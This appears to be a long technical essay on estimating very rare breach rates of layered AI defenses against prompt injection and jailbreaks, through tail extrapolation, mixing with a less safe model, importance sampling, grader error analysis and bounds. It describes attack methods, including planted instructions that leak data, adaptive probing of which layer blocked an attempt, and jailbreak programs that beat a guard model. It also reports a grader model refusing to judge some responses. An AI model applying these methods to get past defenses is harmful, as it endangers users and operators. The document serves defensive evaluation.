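Suppose the one-in-100 attack succeeds with probability 10^−10 and the one-in-1,000 attack with probability 10^−8. On the Gumbel line, the size of the exponent shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in the number of attacks. On another curve through the same two points, it shrinks by 2 each time. Between those points, the two curves' success probabilities never differ by more than 14%, so ten noisy scores wouldn't be enough to tell them apart. But for the one-in-a-million attack, the Gumbel line gives a success probability of 8 in 100,000, while the other curve gives 1 in 100, which is 125 times as high.

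Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish this error, which comes from the curvature of the tail, from two others. The first comes from noise in the highest test scores and occurs even if the tail is perfectly straight. With the usual way of ranking scores, this noise tends to make the forecast too high, which may be why most errors in the original experiments were overestimates. The second occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of risky query that the test happens to lack, and it makes the forecast too low.

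The running example has this last problem. A test of 100 attacks contains no hard attack 37% of the time. In that case, each attack in the test has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a full breach, and the scores contain no sign that the worst of the next 10,000 attacks will get through one time in eight.

The forecast can fail even when it extrapolates to a set of prompts only a few times larger. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

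A tester can run the same kind of check by fitting the line to a random tenth of the test queries and using it to forecast the highest scores in the rest. This can expose a bend in the tail or a risky kind of query that appears only in the larger sample, but not a kind that is missing from both.

Schwarzer and Niekum also propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a set of prompts at random, use the smaller part to forecast the worst scores in the larger part, and train the model to reduce the error. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But a version without safeguards improved the forecast partly by making the model less safe, raising the highest leak probability from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore ignore any part of the training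 signal that would raise a prompt's risk score.

### From a less safe model back to the real one

Developers often have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before its safety training. Failures that are rare in the real model may be common in this version. Logit-path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, mixes the two models and uses the trend in the failure rate to estimate the rate for the real model alone.

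The mixing happens at every token. For each possible next token *u*, the mixed model's probability is given by

ln p_t(u) = (1 − t) · ln p_real(u) + t · ln p_unsafe(u) − ln Z,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. At t = 0 this is the real model, and at t = 1 it is the less safe one. The tester measures the failure rate at several values of *t* where failures are common but still below 50%, plots the logarithm of the rate against *t*, and extends a straight line to t = 0.

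A straight line is plausible because the log odds between any two possible next tokens change linearly with *t*. But Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) note in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that the failure rate doesn't have to follow one, because it adds up the probabilities of many different outputs.

The first test mixed Qwen 3 4B with a copy altered to remove its refusals. The researchers tried to identify which harmful requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 runs would produce at least one in 100,000. Direct sampling needed up to 30 times as many runs to sort the requests equally well. The saving in runs applies to ranking requests by risk, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

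Reichherzer and colleagues tested the accuracy of the rates themselves. They used Qwen3-8B models trained to write secure code, which occasionally still write insecure code. Their version needs only one batch of about 1,000 graded outputs, taken at a single value of *t*, because the failures in that batch also reveal the slope of the line. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is an average over those outputs:

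d ln P / dt = average of d ln p_t(y) / dt over the failing outputs *y*.

The tester can calculate each term from the two models' token probabilities. *t* can also exceed 1, which pushes the model further from its safety training than the less safe version is. If 10% of outputs fail at *t* = 4 and the slope is 2, the estimate for the real model is 0.1 · e^(−8), or about 3.4 in 100,000. A 10% error in the slope would change this estimate by a factor of 2.2.

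In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the direct count, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000. On the longer coding tasks, the worst estimates were about 8 times too low and 5 times too high.

The same batch can also give an importance-sampling estimate. This doesn't assume a straight line, but it requires the altered model to produce the same kinds of failure as the real model. In one case the altered model produced almost none of them, and the importance-sampling estimate was 77 times too low, while the extrapolation was only 31% too high. When the altered model covered nearly all the real failures, importance sampling was usually more accurate. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a useful warning that one of them may be badly off.

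On short tasks, the extrapolation needed about a quarter as many graded outputs as an importance-sampling method that first runs a graded pilot test, but it had to generate almost as many outputs in total. Agent tests would therefore benefit less if running the agent costs more than grading the result.

### Failures that the less safe model doesn't share

One objection to logit-path extrapolation is that the less safe model may fail differently from the real one. Suppose an agent can leak data by email or in the address of a web page. As *t* rises from 0 to 1, email leaks increase from one in a million runs to one in ten, along a straight line on the logarithmic plot. Leaks through web addresses stay at one in 10,000 runs at every *t*.

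At t = 0.6, the total failure rate is 0.11%, compared with 0.10% for email alone. At t = 0.8, the two differ by 1%. A tester who measures only in this range will see an almost perfectly straight line and estimate one leak per million runs, when the real rate is 101 per million. The curves begin to separate clearly around t = 0.4, where 100,000 runs would produce about 20 leaks instead of the 10 expected from email alone.

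Besides extending the measurements to lower values of *t*, the tester can read the failures and check whether the kinds of failure change as *t* changes. One suggested remedy is a different mixing rule that limits how much any token's probability can rise, so that the less safe model's most common kind of failure can't displace the others. It isn't clear whether the failure rate would still follow a straight line under that rule.

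The evidence so far comes from single answers by small models with no surrounding defenses. In a full stack, a less safe agent model might follow every planted instruction, but the outer layers would still stop most of the resulting actions. If three outer layers behaved like those in the running example, even the least safe version would cause only 1,251 full breaches per million attacks, so the tester would still have few failures to fit a line to.

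### From a weakened stack to the complete one

Another way to make breaches more frequent is to remove some of the layers. In the running example, each layer alone misses 14,900 attacks per million, and any two jointly miss 2,599. Suppose a tester has measured both figures almost exactly and wants to infer how many attacks get past all three layers. As noted earlier, results for pairs don't determine this number, so the estimate depends on how the tester assumes the layers' misses are related.

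| Assumption | Full breaches per million |
|---|---|
| Each pair of layers has a blind spot that the third layer always covers | 1 |
| The third layer reduces breaches by the same factor as the second | 453 |
| 1% of attacks are hard for all three layers, as in the running example | 1,251 |
| Some causes defeat all three layers at once (the beta-factor model) | 2,450 |

All four assumptions fit the one-layer and two-layer results. For the first row, suppose that for each pair of layers, a separate 0.25% of attacks always gets past that pair but never past the third layer. Each layer independently misses 1% of the remaining attacks. A single layer then misses 14,925 attacks per million, and both layers in any given pair miss 2,599. No realistic test could distinguish these rates from those in the running example, which has about 1,250 times as many full breaches.

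The second row is the estimate a tester would get by drawing a straight line through the two results on a logarithmic plot. If the tester also plotted the undefended agent, where every attack succeeds, they would see that this estimate is too optimistic, because the first layer reduces breaches by a factor of 67 and the second by a factor of only 5.7. The third reduces them by a factor of 2.1, but the tester can learn this only by testing it on attacks that have got past the other two.

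With four or more layers, the tester can partly check the extrapolation before forecasting the breach rate for the complete stack. The tester uses the results for single layers and pairs to predict those for three layers, then compares the prediction with the measured results. A wrong prediction would rule out the assumed relationship between the layers, but a correct one would support it only up to three layers, because a fourth might share a weakness with the others that the smaller stacks don't reveal.

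Weakening a layer, for example by making a filter block only the most suspicious text, gives more points on the curve than removing the layer does. But the curve can still level off outside the measured range. If the filter can't read text in images, instructions hidden there will get through at every setting, but they will be a small share of the breaches until the filter is strict enough to stop most other attacks.

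There seems to be no published test of such a forecast for agents. For chat models, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared a stack of seven safeguards with an estimate built from each safeguard's results on its own. The estimate was lower than the measured breach rate in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The estimated share of harmless requests refused was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

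*DefenseComposer* contains the kind of data that a forecast for agents would need, though it was collected for a different purpose. The researchers took five stacks of four defenses and tested every smaller combination that kept the same order, using the same tasks and attacks. The number of layers is evidently a poor guide to a stack's strength. Without defenses, 13.3% of attacks succeeded. Adding two defenses that rewrite or shorten untrusted text lowered this only to 11.3%, while adding two that mark the boundaries of untrusted content and restrict the available tools lowered it to 0.4%.

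Combining even two defenses can also leave these tests with no breaches to count. Each combination faced 240 attacks, and one pair of defenses stopped all of them. Even if the attacks were independent, that result would only show that the pair's breach rate is below about 1.25%, and it would provide no trend to extrapolate to larger stacks.

Interactions between layers can also distort the trend. One of the four-defense stacks stopped every attack but let the agent complete only 5% of its legitimate tasks. When the researchers fixed how its defenses passed information to each other, the agent completed 35% of its tasks, and still no attack succeeded. Before the fix, some attacks may have failed only because the agent could do very little, so the stack's breach rate would be misleading in an extrapolation.

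## How can an estimate of a very rare breach be checked?

Importance sampling, splitting and extrapolation can all give estimates that look precise but are far too low. The most direct check is to try a method on a problem with a known answer. The event has to be too rare to count within the method's normal budget, but common enough to count with a much larger one.

### Comparing estimators with known answers

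*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) reports the first systematic test of this kind on language models. The researchers used three very small transformers, with one, two and four processing blocks, and gave them random sequences of tokens from eight sources, such as English words, Python code and hexadecimal characters. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. They measured these rates by running each model 4.3 billion times per source, then chose up to 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method got about 65,000 runs per target, too few for most of these events to occur even once in direct sampling.

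Two of the methods used importance sampling. The token-by-token method made each input token more or less likely according to its average effect on the target's score. The random-walk method changed whole sequences one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that affect the score only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations and didn't need to find any input that causes the event. The first fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The second, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), split each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate was the share of these that would make the model choose the target. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, much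 as multiplying miss rates assumes that the layers are independent.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *x* of a true rate *p* by the loss

p/x − ln(p/x) − 1.

The loss is zero for an exact estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The two importance sampling methods did best. On the largest model, the random-walk method had an average loss of 1.48, about the same as an estimate four times too low or eleven times too high. The token-by-token method was better on the smallest model. QLD came third on average, and the normal curve was only slightly better than giving every token the same constant estimate.

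These scores depend on a correction that a tester couldn't apply in practice. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the target, so its estimate was zero and its loss infinite. Wu and Hilton replaced every estimate *x* with a·x^c + b, choosing *a*, *b* and *c* to minimize the loss against the known answers. To avoid overfitting, they fitted the correction for each token on the other tokens. A tester estimating an unknown breach rate has no known answers to fit the correction to.

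### The best method depends on the cost of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without this correction in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). They also fixed a bug in QLD and added their own method, adaptive splitting on activations. The method starts with 2,000 activations. Each stage keeps the 40% that come closest to making the model choose the target, copies them to bring the total back to 2,000, and makes many small random changes to each. At that rate, it takes about 23 stages to reach an event with a probability of one in a billion. The method rarely gives an estimate of zero, because an activation can move gradually towards the target, whereas a search through text may never find a sequence that works.

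To compare methods that sometimes return zero, the researchers use a loss that stays finite:

∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^α dt, taken between the estimate *x* and the true rate *p*.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the loss is close to Wu and Hilton's. When averaging over tokens, the researchers also weight each loss so that the rarest tokens count about as much as the others.

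The table gives average losses for the largest of the three models. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Method | Wu and Hilton, with the correction | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Underestimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.48 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.92 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 2.16 | 47 | 857 |
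| Splitting on activations | – | 28 | 4,547 |
| Normal curve | 2.48 | – | – |
| Same estimate for every token | 2.62 | – | – |

Without the correction, the importance-sampling methods fall from first to last, because their estimates of zero count as severe underestimates. Whether splitting or QLD ranks higher depends on the penalty. Splitting's estimates are roughly centered on the true rates but scatter widely, so some are far too low. QLD's estimates are usually too high.

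Suppose one method's estimates are always 100 times too high, while another's are exactly right for 95% of events and 100 times too low for the rest. The first scores 3.6 on Wu and Hilton's loss and the second scores 4.7. Lower is better, so the first method ranks higher even though it is never right. People deciding whether to release an agent might agree with that ranking, because an underestimate could lead to a disaster and an overestimate to an unnecessary extra layer of defense. But they would probably prefer the second method, which is usually right, if they were choosing between two stacks of defenses.

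QLD's tendency to overestimate isn't a dependable safety margin. At α = 2, its average loss on the two-block model was about 5 or less for several sources but 14,600 for hexadecimal text, which can only come from serious underestimates. The direction of its error depends on how a model's activations are distributed, so it could differ for another model.

The "known" answers are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a rate of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. Splitting still beat QLD when they gave more weight to the rarest of the remaining tokens.

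### Checks that work when the true rate is unknown

A tester can check an estimator by making breaches common enough to count, then comparing its estimate with the measured rate. Both research teams tuned their methods on tokens with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which direct sampling can measure. For an agent, the tester could remove a layer. In the running example, two layers jointly miss 2,599 attacks per million, so 100,000 attacks would produce about 260 breaches and give the rate to within about 6%. An estimator that gets this rate wrong is unlikely to get the rate for all three layers right.

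An estimator's success on less rare events is weaker evidence than a failure would be, because its error can grow as events become rarer. Splitting on activations did well enough on less rare tokens for Parulekar and Liu to settle on its design, but some of its estimates for rarer tokens were more than a thousand times too low. QLD's overestimates also grew as events became rarer. It's therefore worth comparing the estimator with direct counts at several levels of rarity. If the error grows from 10% to 50% to a factor of three as the rate falls, it will probably be worse still at the even lower rate being estimated.

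Ordinary test runs can also contradict an estimate that is much too low. Multiplying the miss rates in the running example gives 3.3 breaches per million. At that rate, 1,000 direct runs would have only a 0.3% chance of containing a breach, compared with 71% at the true rate. A single breach in a small test can therefore discredit an estimate, even though the test is too small to produce a good one.

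Repeating an estimate independently measures its random error but not its bias. Parulekar and Liu ran their splitting method five times on each of 264 tokens. The estimates for one token typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 or less, while the average errors for different tokens varied by factors of 5 to more than 1,000. Differences between repeats accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. The usual diagnostics for the method's random changes also looked normal in runs whose results were far too low.

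Adding runs has the same limitation. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its accuracy improved but leveled off before matching importance sampling. The remaining error came from QLD's assumption of independence.

A tester can check an estimate by changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. The splitting method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and Parulekar and Liu tried several shapes on 12 tokens per source. For hexadecimal text, a normal curve made 92% of the estimates at least a thousand times too low. As the tails got heavier, this share fell to 50%, 8% and 0%. A tester wouldn't know which curve was right, but would see that the estimate depended heavily on the choice. For two other sources, the choice made little difference.

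**Inspecting the weights.** In importance sampling, a low effective sample size among the breaches suggests that a few runs determine the estimate. The average weight over all runs should also be close to 1. If it is clearly lower, the proposal rarely or never draws some part of the real distribution. But this second check would miss the image attacks in the earlier example, which cause most of the breaches but make up only 0.2% of attacks. If the proposal never draws them, the expected average falls only to 0.998, a smaller change than the variation of about 0.01 due to chance in a test of 10,000 runs.

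Agreement between two methods is reassuring to the extent that they would fail for different reasons. Wu and Hilton give a theoretical example where importance sampling fails and extrapolation works. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Importance sampling would return zero, and the tester would notice that the two estimates disagree. QLD and splitting on activations are less independent of each other than they seem, because both treat some parts of the activations as unrelated. If two methods use the same attack distribution and the same grader, their agreement doesn't show whether the distribution or the grader is right.

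The tester can also plant a flaw of known frequency in a test copy of the defenses. Suppose 20 attacks per million are in Portuguese, arrive in a calendar invitation and mention an invoice. The tester makes every layer allow exactly these attacks, then asks someone who doesn't know what to look for to repeat the estimate. The result should rise by about 20 per million, less any of these attacks that already got through. If it doesn't, the method can miss a weakness of that size.

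Detecting one planted flaw is weak evidence that the estimator would detect others, so the tester should plant several kinds. If the estimator detects ten out of ten, the 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate for flaws like those ten is 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. Real weaknesses may be harder to find, particularly if they involve something the tester didn't think to plant. The breach rate a planted flaw produces must also be large enough to stand out from the estimate's normal variation.

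### When the grader makes mistakes

All of these methods need a grader that can distinguish a breach from a harmless run. Let *p* be the true breach rate, *s* the share of real breaches that the grader flags (its recall) and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake (its false-positive rate). The recorded breach rate is then

r = p · s + (1 − p) · f.

Suppose the true breach rate is 1 in 100,000 runs, and the grader catches every breach but wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. A million runs would then produce about 10 real breaches and 1,000 false alarms. About 99% of the recorded breaches would be false, and the recorded rate would be about 100 times too high.

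In principle, the tester can correct for this by solving for *p*:

p = (r − f) / (s − f).

But the corrected breach rate is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the tester's figure for *f* is 1% too low, the corrected rate is twice the true one, and if it is 1% too high, the corrected rate is zero. Measuring *f* to within 1% takes about ten million harmless runs. With a perfect grader, that many runs would measure the breach rate directly with a relative error of 10%.

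Importance sampling doesn't correct the grader's errors, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the grader *flags* a run rather than how often a breach happens. With this grader, a test of the running example would converge on about 2,250 breaches per million instead of 1,251.

It's better to avoid false positives than to correct for them. The layers' logs show which actions they allowed, so the grader needs to see only the runs that got past every layer. Sometimes a program can check whether the harm occurred, for example by testing whether a dummy password reached the attacker's server. Otherwise, people can review the flagged runs, of which there are about a thousand per million in the example.

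Missed breaches are harder to find, since they are scattered among all the runs the grader didn't flag, but they usually affect the estimate less. A recall of 0.69 makes the count of real breaches 31% too low and raises the rule-of-three limit from 3/*n* to about 4.3/*n*. The error is much more serious if the grader misses an entire kind of breach that causes most of the harm.

While testing defenses against jailbreaks, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how consistently an automated grader labels breaches. They compared 6,474 pairs of calls that gave the grader the same prompt, at the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. The breach label differed in 4.7% of pairs, so they had the grader judge each response five times and used the majority label.

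Taking a majority vote over several grader calls reduces random errors. If each call wrongly flags a harmless response 1% of the time, and the calls err independently, a majority of five wrongly flags it about 1 time in 100,000. If the true breach rate is also 1 in 100,000, there is still about one false breach for every real one. Voting doesn't help when something about the response misleads the grader every time.

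The grader also refused to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly ones from successful attacks. A model from another developer judged 167 of the 240 to be breaches. Counting the grader's refusals as harmless would have made the measured attack success rate 7 to 9 percentage points too low for the defenses that let most attacks through.

One of the researchers then labeled 618 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. Judged against these labels, the grader caught 69% of the breaches (its recall), and 85% of the responses it flagged were breaches (its precision). Most of the sample was difficult cases, where the grader had refused or its five votes had split, so these figures don't describe its performance on typical responses. When the votes had split, the grader agreed with the researcher no more often than chance. The researcher gave 7% of the responses a different label on a second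 reading.

The precision of 0.85 would be misleading for rare breaches. The human labeled 494 of the 618 responses as breaches, and the grader wrongly flagged 60 of the other 124, a false-positive rate of 48%. Its precision was high only because breaches were so common in this sample.

### An estimate belongs to one configuration

The system under test can change without the tester noticing. In Yang's study, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5, so the Opus results mix two versions. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was the field recording which model had answered. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud and infrastructure collection but only 32% of those in the collection Yang's team had used to tune the rules, so comparing the judge's results on the two collections would partly compare two models.

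Versions of the same model can have very different miss rates. On the lenient count, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Opus missed 72 actions in one collection of verdicts and 48 in another with the same recorded version, though Yang submitted the actions differently. The gap between judge pairs and rule-plus-judge pairs remained, but a breach rate depends on the individual miss rates.

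If a model changes partway through a test, the measured breach rate is an average that may not match either version's rate. Suppose a stack fails once per million attacks with one version of its judge and 100 times per million with another. A test that uses each version half the time would give about 50 failures per million, which is about 50 times the true rate for the first version and about half the true rate for the second.

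A report of a breach rate should record the model that actually answered each call, its instructions and sampling settings, the layers and their order, the tools, the attack distribution and the grader. Even then, an exact rerun may be impossible. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model always choosing its most likely token, and 6.3% of the responses differed. The way the software grouped the prompts caused small differences in the arithmetic, and these could change the model's choice when two tokens were almost equally likely.

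After an update, the tester can start by rerunning attacks that previously got through or came close. This shows whether the old weaknesses remain, but it can't detect new ones, so the updated stack also needs a fresh estimate.

### What a guarantee can cover

Some methods replace an estimate with a bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They treat all possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a branch is the product of its token probabilities, and once an answer has become harmful, every continuation counts as harmful. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches found so far gives the bound. It holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, because unexplored branches can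 only add to the total.

The search requires the model's token probabilities and uses its activations to decide which branches to explore first. If the activations are a poor guide, the bound will be low but still valid. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no harmful answers in any of the reported comparisons, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually gave a positive bound, though it was sometimes extremely small and never more than about 1.3 in a million. Each experiment, including tests of several sampling settings, took about an hour on one Nvidia H100, a high-end AI chip.

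"Harmful" here means whatever the grader labels harmful. In several of the experiments, the grader was a list of three terms, and any answer containing one of them counted as harmful. The proof doesn't cover errors in such a list.

A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but a developer needs an upper bound to show that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues still use the Clopper-Pearson interval for the upper bound. In one experiment, the upper bound was about 5%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound of about 4 in 10 million.

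The tree search could guarantee an upper bound only if it covered nearly all of the probability. To prove that harmful answers have a total probability below one in a million, it would have to find harmless answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999%. If each token of a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so the search would have to check billions of such answers.

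Lin and colleagues search a similar tree for agents, in which the model's text alternates with the results of its tool calls. Their program, BOA, ignores any trajectory, or complete sequence of text and actions, whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold is a chosen fraction of the typical probability for text of that length, since otherwise every long trajectory would fall below it. The safety score is

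(probability of safe trajectories above the threshold) / (probability of all trajectories above the threshold).

BOA extends the text four tokens at a time. It first explores a wide range of beginnings, then concentrates on branches that a judge model rates as dangerous. In principle, it could exhaust the tree and certify that no trajectory above the probability threshold is unsafe. That certificate wouldn't limit the total probability of unsafe behavior. If there were a billion unsafe trajectories just below the threshold, each with a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, the agent would behave unsafely once in 10,000 runs. The certificate also depends on the judge model being right and on the tools responding as they did in the test.

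The researchers limited each search to ten minutes, and when a search ran out of time, they filled in the unexplored parts with a few random continuations. The reported scores are therefore estimates, but they did reveal risks that a single run had missed. On prompts where all four tested models had behaved safely when always choosing the most likely token, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an average score of 0.88, so about 12% of the estimated probability was on unsafe trajectories. Searches took an average of two to six minutes per prompt on H100 chips, depending on the model, so 1,000 attacks would take between 34 and 99 hours.

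Both methods deal with one prompt at a time, so they bound or estimate *p(a)* for a single attack. Suppose a tester had a guaranteed lower bound *L(a)* and upper bound *U(a)* for every attack in some set. The end-to-end failure rate would then satisfy

Σ w(a) · L(a) ≤ P ≤ Σ w(a) · U(a) + (share of attacks outside the set),

where the sums cover only the attacks in the set. The upper bound has to count every unexamined attack as a possible breach. If the tester has examined a thousand attacks out of the millions that might arrive, and these make up 1% of the distribution, the guarantee allows a breach rate of at least 99%. Getting a useful upper limit requires drawing the attacks at random from the attack distribution, and the result then holds only with a stated level of confidence.

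## What does the estimate say about an attacker who adapts and tries again?

The end-to-end failure rate is a weighted average, Σ w(a) · p(a), and every method so far uses fixed weights *w(a)* that testers chose or copied from past attacks. In deployment, attackers determine the weights, and an adaptive attacker shifts them towards the attacks that get through. The breach rate can then rise many times over even though the layers are the same as in the test.

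### How far an average limits the worst case

In the running example, the breach rate is 1,251 per million. An attacker who sends only hard attacks gets past the same layers 12.5% of the time, 100 times as often.

A low average does put some limit on the worst case. The average includes the term *w(a) · p(a)* for every attack, and no term is negative, so

p(a) ≤ P / w(a).

If P is one in a million and an attack makes up one in 10,000 of the distribution, that attack succeeds at most 1% of the time. If it makes up one in a billion, the limit is above 100%, so the attack could work every time. An attack nobody has thought of yet makes up none of the distribution, so P contains no information about it.

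Attackers don't need to know the weaknesses in advance. Suppose an attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt, perhaps from the wording of the error message, and that variations on a hard attack are also hard. In the running example, about one attack in 67 gets past the first layer, and 34% of those are hard. Variations on an attack that gets past the first layer therefore breach the whole stack about 4.2% of the time. About one attack in 385 gets past two layers, and 96% of those are hard, so their variations succeed 12% of the time. A few hundred attempts are therefore enough to raise the attacker's success rate almost 100-fold. The attacker works much like a tester who uses splitting, but doesn't need to correct the result afterwards. Returning the same message whichever layer blocks the attempt would make this more difficult.

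### Three measurements that are easy to confuse

Layers that look strong in separate tests may not add up to a strong stack once someone attacks them together. In their August 2026 study of jailbreak defenses, Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that a tester might measure:

- how many harmful requests get past every layer when the attacker works on one layer at a time and can word the request differently for each
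- how often the layers miss the same prompt when all of them examine it, which is the joint miss rate
- how many requests get through when the attacker works on the assembled stack

Two layers can fail on the same request without failing on the same prompt. Suppose an attacker can get the same 70 of 100 harmful requests past each layer separately, but each layer stops every prompt that worked on the other. A tester could accurately report either that the layers share 70 weaknesses or that they never fail together. Neither result shows what would happen if the attacker searched for prompts that get past both layers at once. There may be no such prompts, or there may be one for nearly every request.

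Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on two small open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per defense. Each attempt was a whole search by an automated attack program, which typically tried about 720 prompts for one request and took the defense into account. Against Vicuna without safeguards, 74% of attempts succeeded.

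When the program attacked Vicuna's layers one at a time, the requests that got past one layer tended to get past the others. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among pairs that didn't include the strongest layer, a guard model (a separate classifier of harmful text). These correlations are weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get out of the model than others. Two runs of the same program against Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of layers was clearly above that. Adjusting for how easy each request was lowered the average correlation between layers from 0.59 to 0.17.

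To measure joint misses, the researchers gave every layer the same 800 prompts from their searches. Two of Vicuna's layers had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts. A layer's block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, one layer blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed how many succeeded, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway.

### Attacking the assembled stack

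The table compares the attack on each complete stack with two figures from attacks on single layers. The "inferred" rate is the share of attempts in which the program beat every layer separately.

| Model and stack | Attack on the whole stack | Inferred from separate attacks | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six layers without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Vicuna, all seven layers | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
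| Llama 2, six layers without the guard model | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama 2, all seven layers | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The seven-layer results contain too few breaches to show a difference. For Vicuna, the three figures correspond to 7, 5 and 9 successes in 300 attempts. For Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed say the zero means they found no successful attack within their search budget, which is a more careful claim than saying the breach rate is zero.

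With six layers, the inferred rate was clearly too low on both models. On Vicuna, the stack did about seven percentage points better than its best layer, but a developer relying on separate tests would have expected more than twice that improvement. The researchers also tried four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers. Chance in the attack program could explain much of it too. Against Vicuna without safeguards, the program succeeds 74% of the time, and its successes in two separate runs have a correlation of 0.62. By the formula for joint misses, both runs succeed on the same request

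0.74² + 0.62 · 0.74 · 0.26 = 67%

of the time. Imagine a stack of two layers that do nothing at all. A tester who attacked each one separately would infer a breach rate of 67%, although an attack on the pair would succeed 74% of the time. That gap of seven points is about as large as the gaps for the four real pairs, which were between 6.7 and 8.7 points. With six layers, the program has six chances to fail by bad luck. A tester could reduce this error by attacking each layer several times and counting a request as vulnerable if any of the searches succeeds.

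### A different attacker can reverse the result

The guard model missed only 3% of the first program's attacks on Vicuna, which made it seem by far the best layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed then used a second attack program, which works differently and tried only about 24 prompts per request. It was generally much weaker, succeeding on 22% of attempts without safeguards, compared with 74% for the first program. But it got past the guard model 19% of the time.

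The guard model stopped nearly all of the first program's successes and hardly any of the second's. This comparison slightly understates the guard model's effectiveness if the program got extra search time when it faced a defense, as it did in the main experiment. Still, someone who had tested with only the first program would have badly overestimated the guard model, the layer that matters most. The seven-layer stack's breach rate of 2.3% also comes from the first program and depends almost entirely on the guard model, so the second program might breach that stack considerably more often.

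An attacker can try both programs, and at least one of them beat the guard model on 64 of the 300 attempts, or 21%. A real attacker could also use other programs, so this isn't a worst case.

Newer models also resist fixed attacks much better than adaptive ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attacks and 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that responded to the model's refusals.

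The exact figures from Vicuna and Llama 2 probably don't carry over to an agent in 2026. The models are small and old, and the tests used single harmful requests with no tools or planted instructions. Stronger systems are also harder to study this way because when a layer stops almost everything, there are too few failures to show whether it fails together with another layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider this an unsolved problem.

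### Ten thousand attempts at one in 10,000

Even an attacker who never adapts can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%.

The result is very different if some attackers succeed more often than others. Suppose 1% of attackers succeed once in 100 attempts and the other 99% never succeed. The average success rate is still one in 10,000, but after 10,000 attempts each, only about 1% of attackers have succeeded at all. Each of them has succeeded about 100 times, so the total number of breaches is the same as if all attackers had the average success rate.

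In general, the share of attackers who succeed within *n* attempts is

1 − E[(1 − p)^n],

where E is the average over attackers, each with their own *p*. For a given average success rate, this share is highest when all attackers have the same chance. Treating them as equal therefore overstates how many will eventually succeed. It also hides the fact that some of them succeed easily. A test with one attempt from each of many attackers can't distinguish the two cases, because it gives one success per 10,000 attempts in both. The tester needs repeated attempts by the same attacker.

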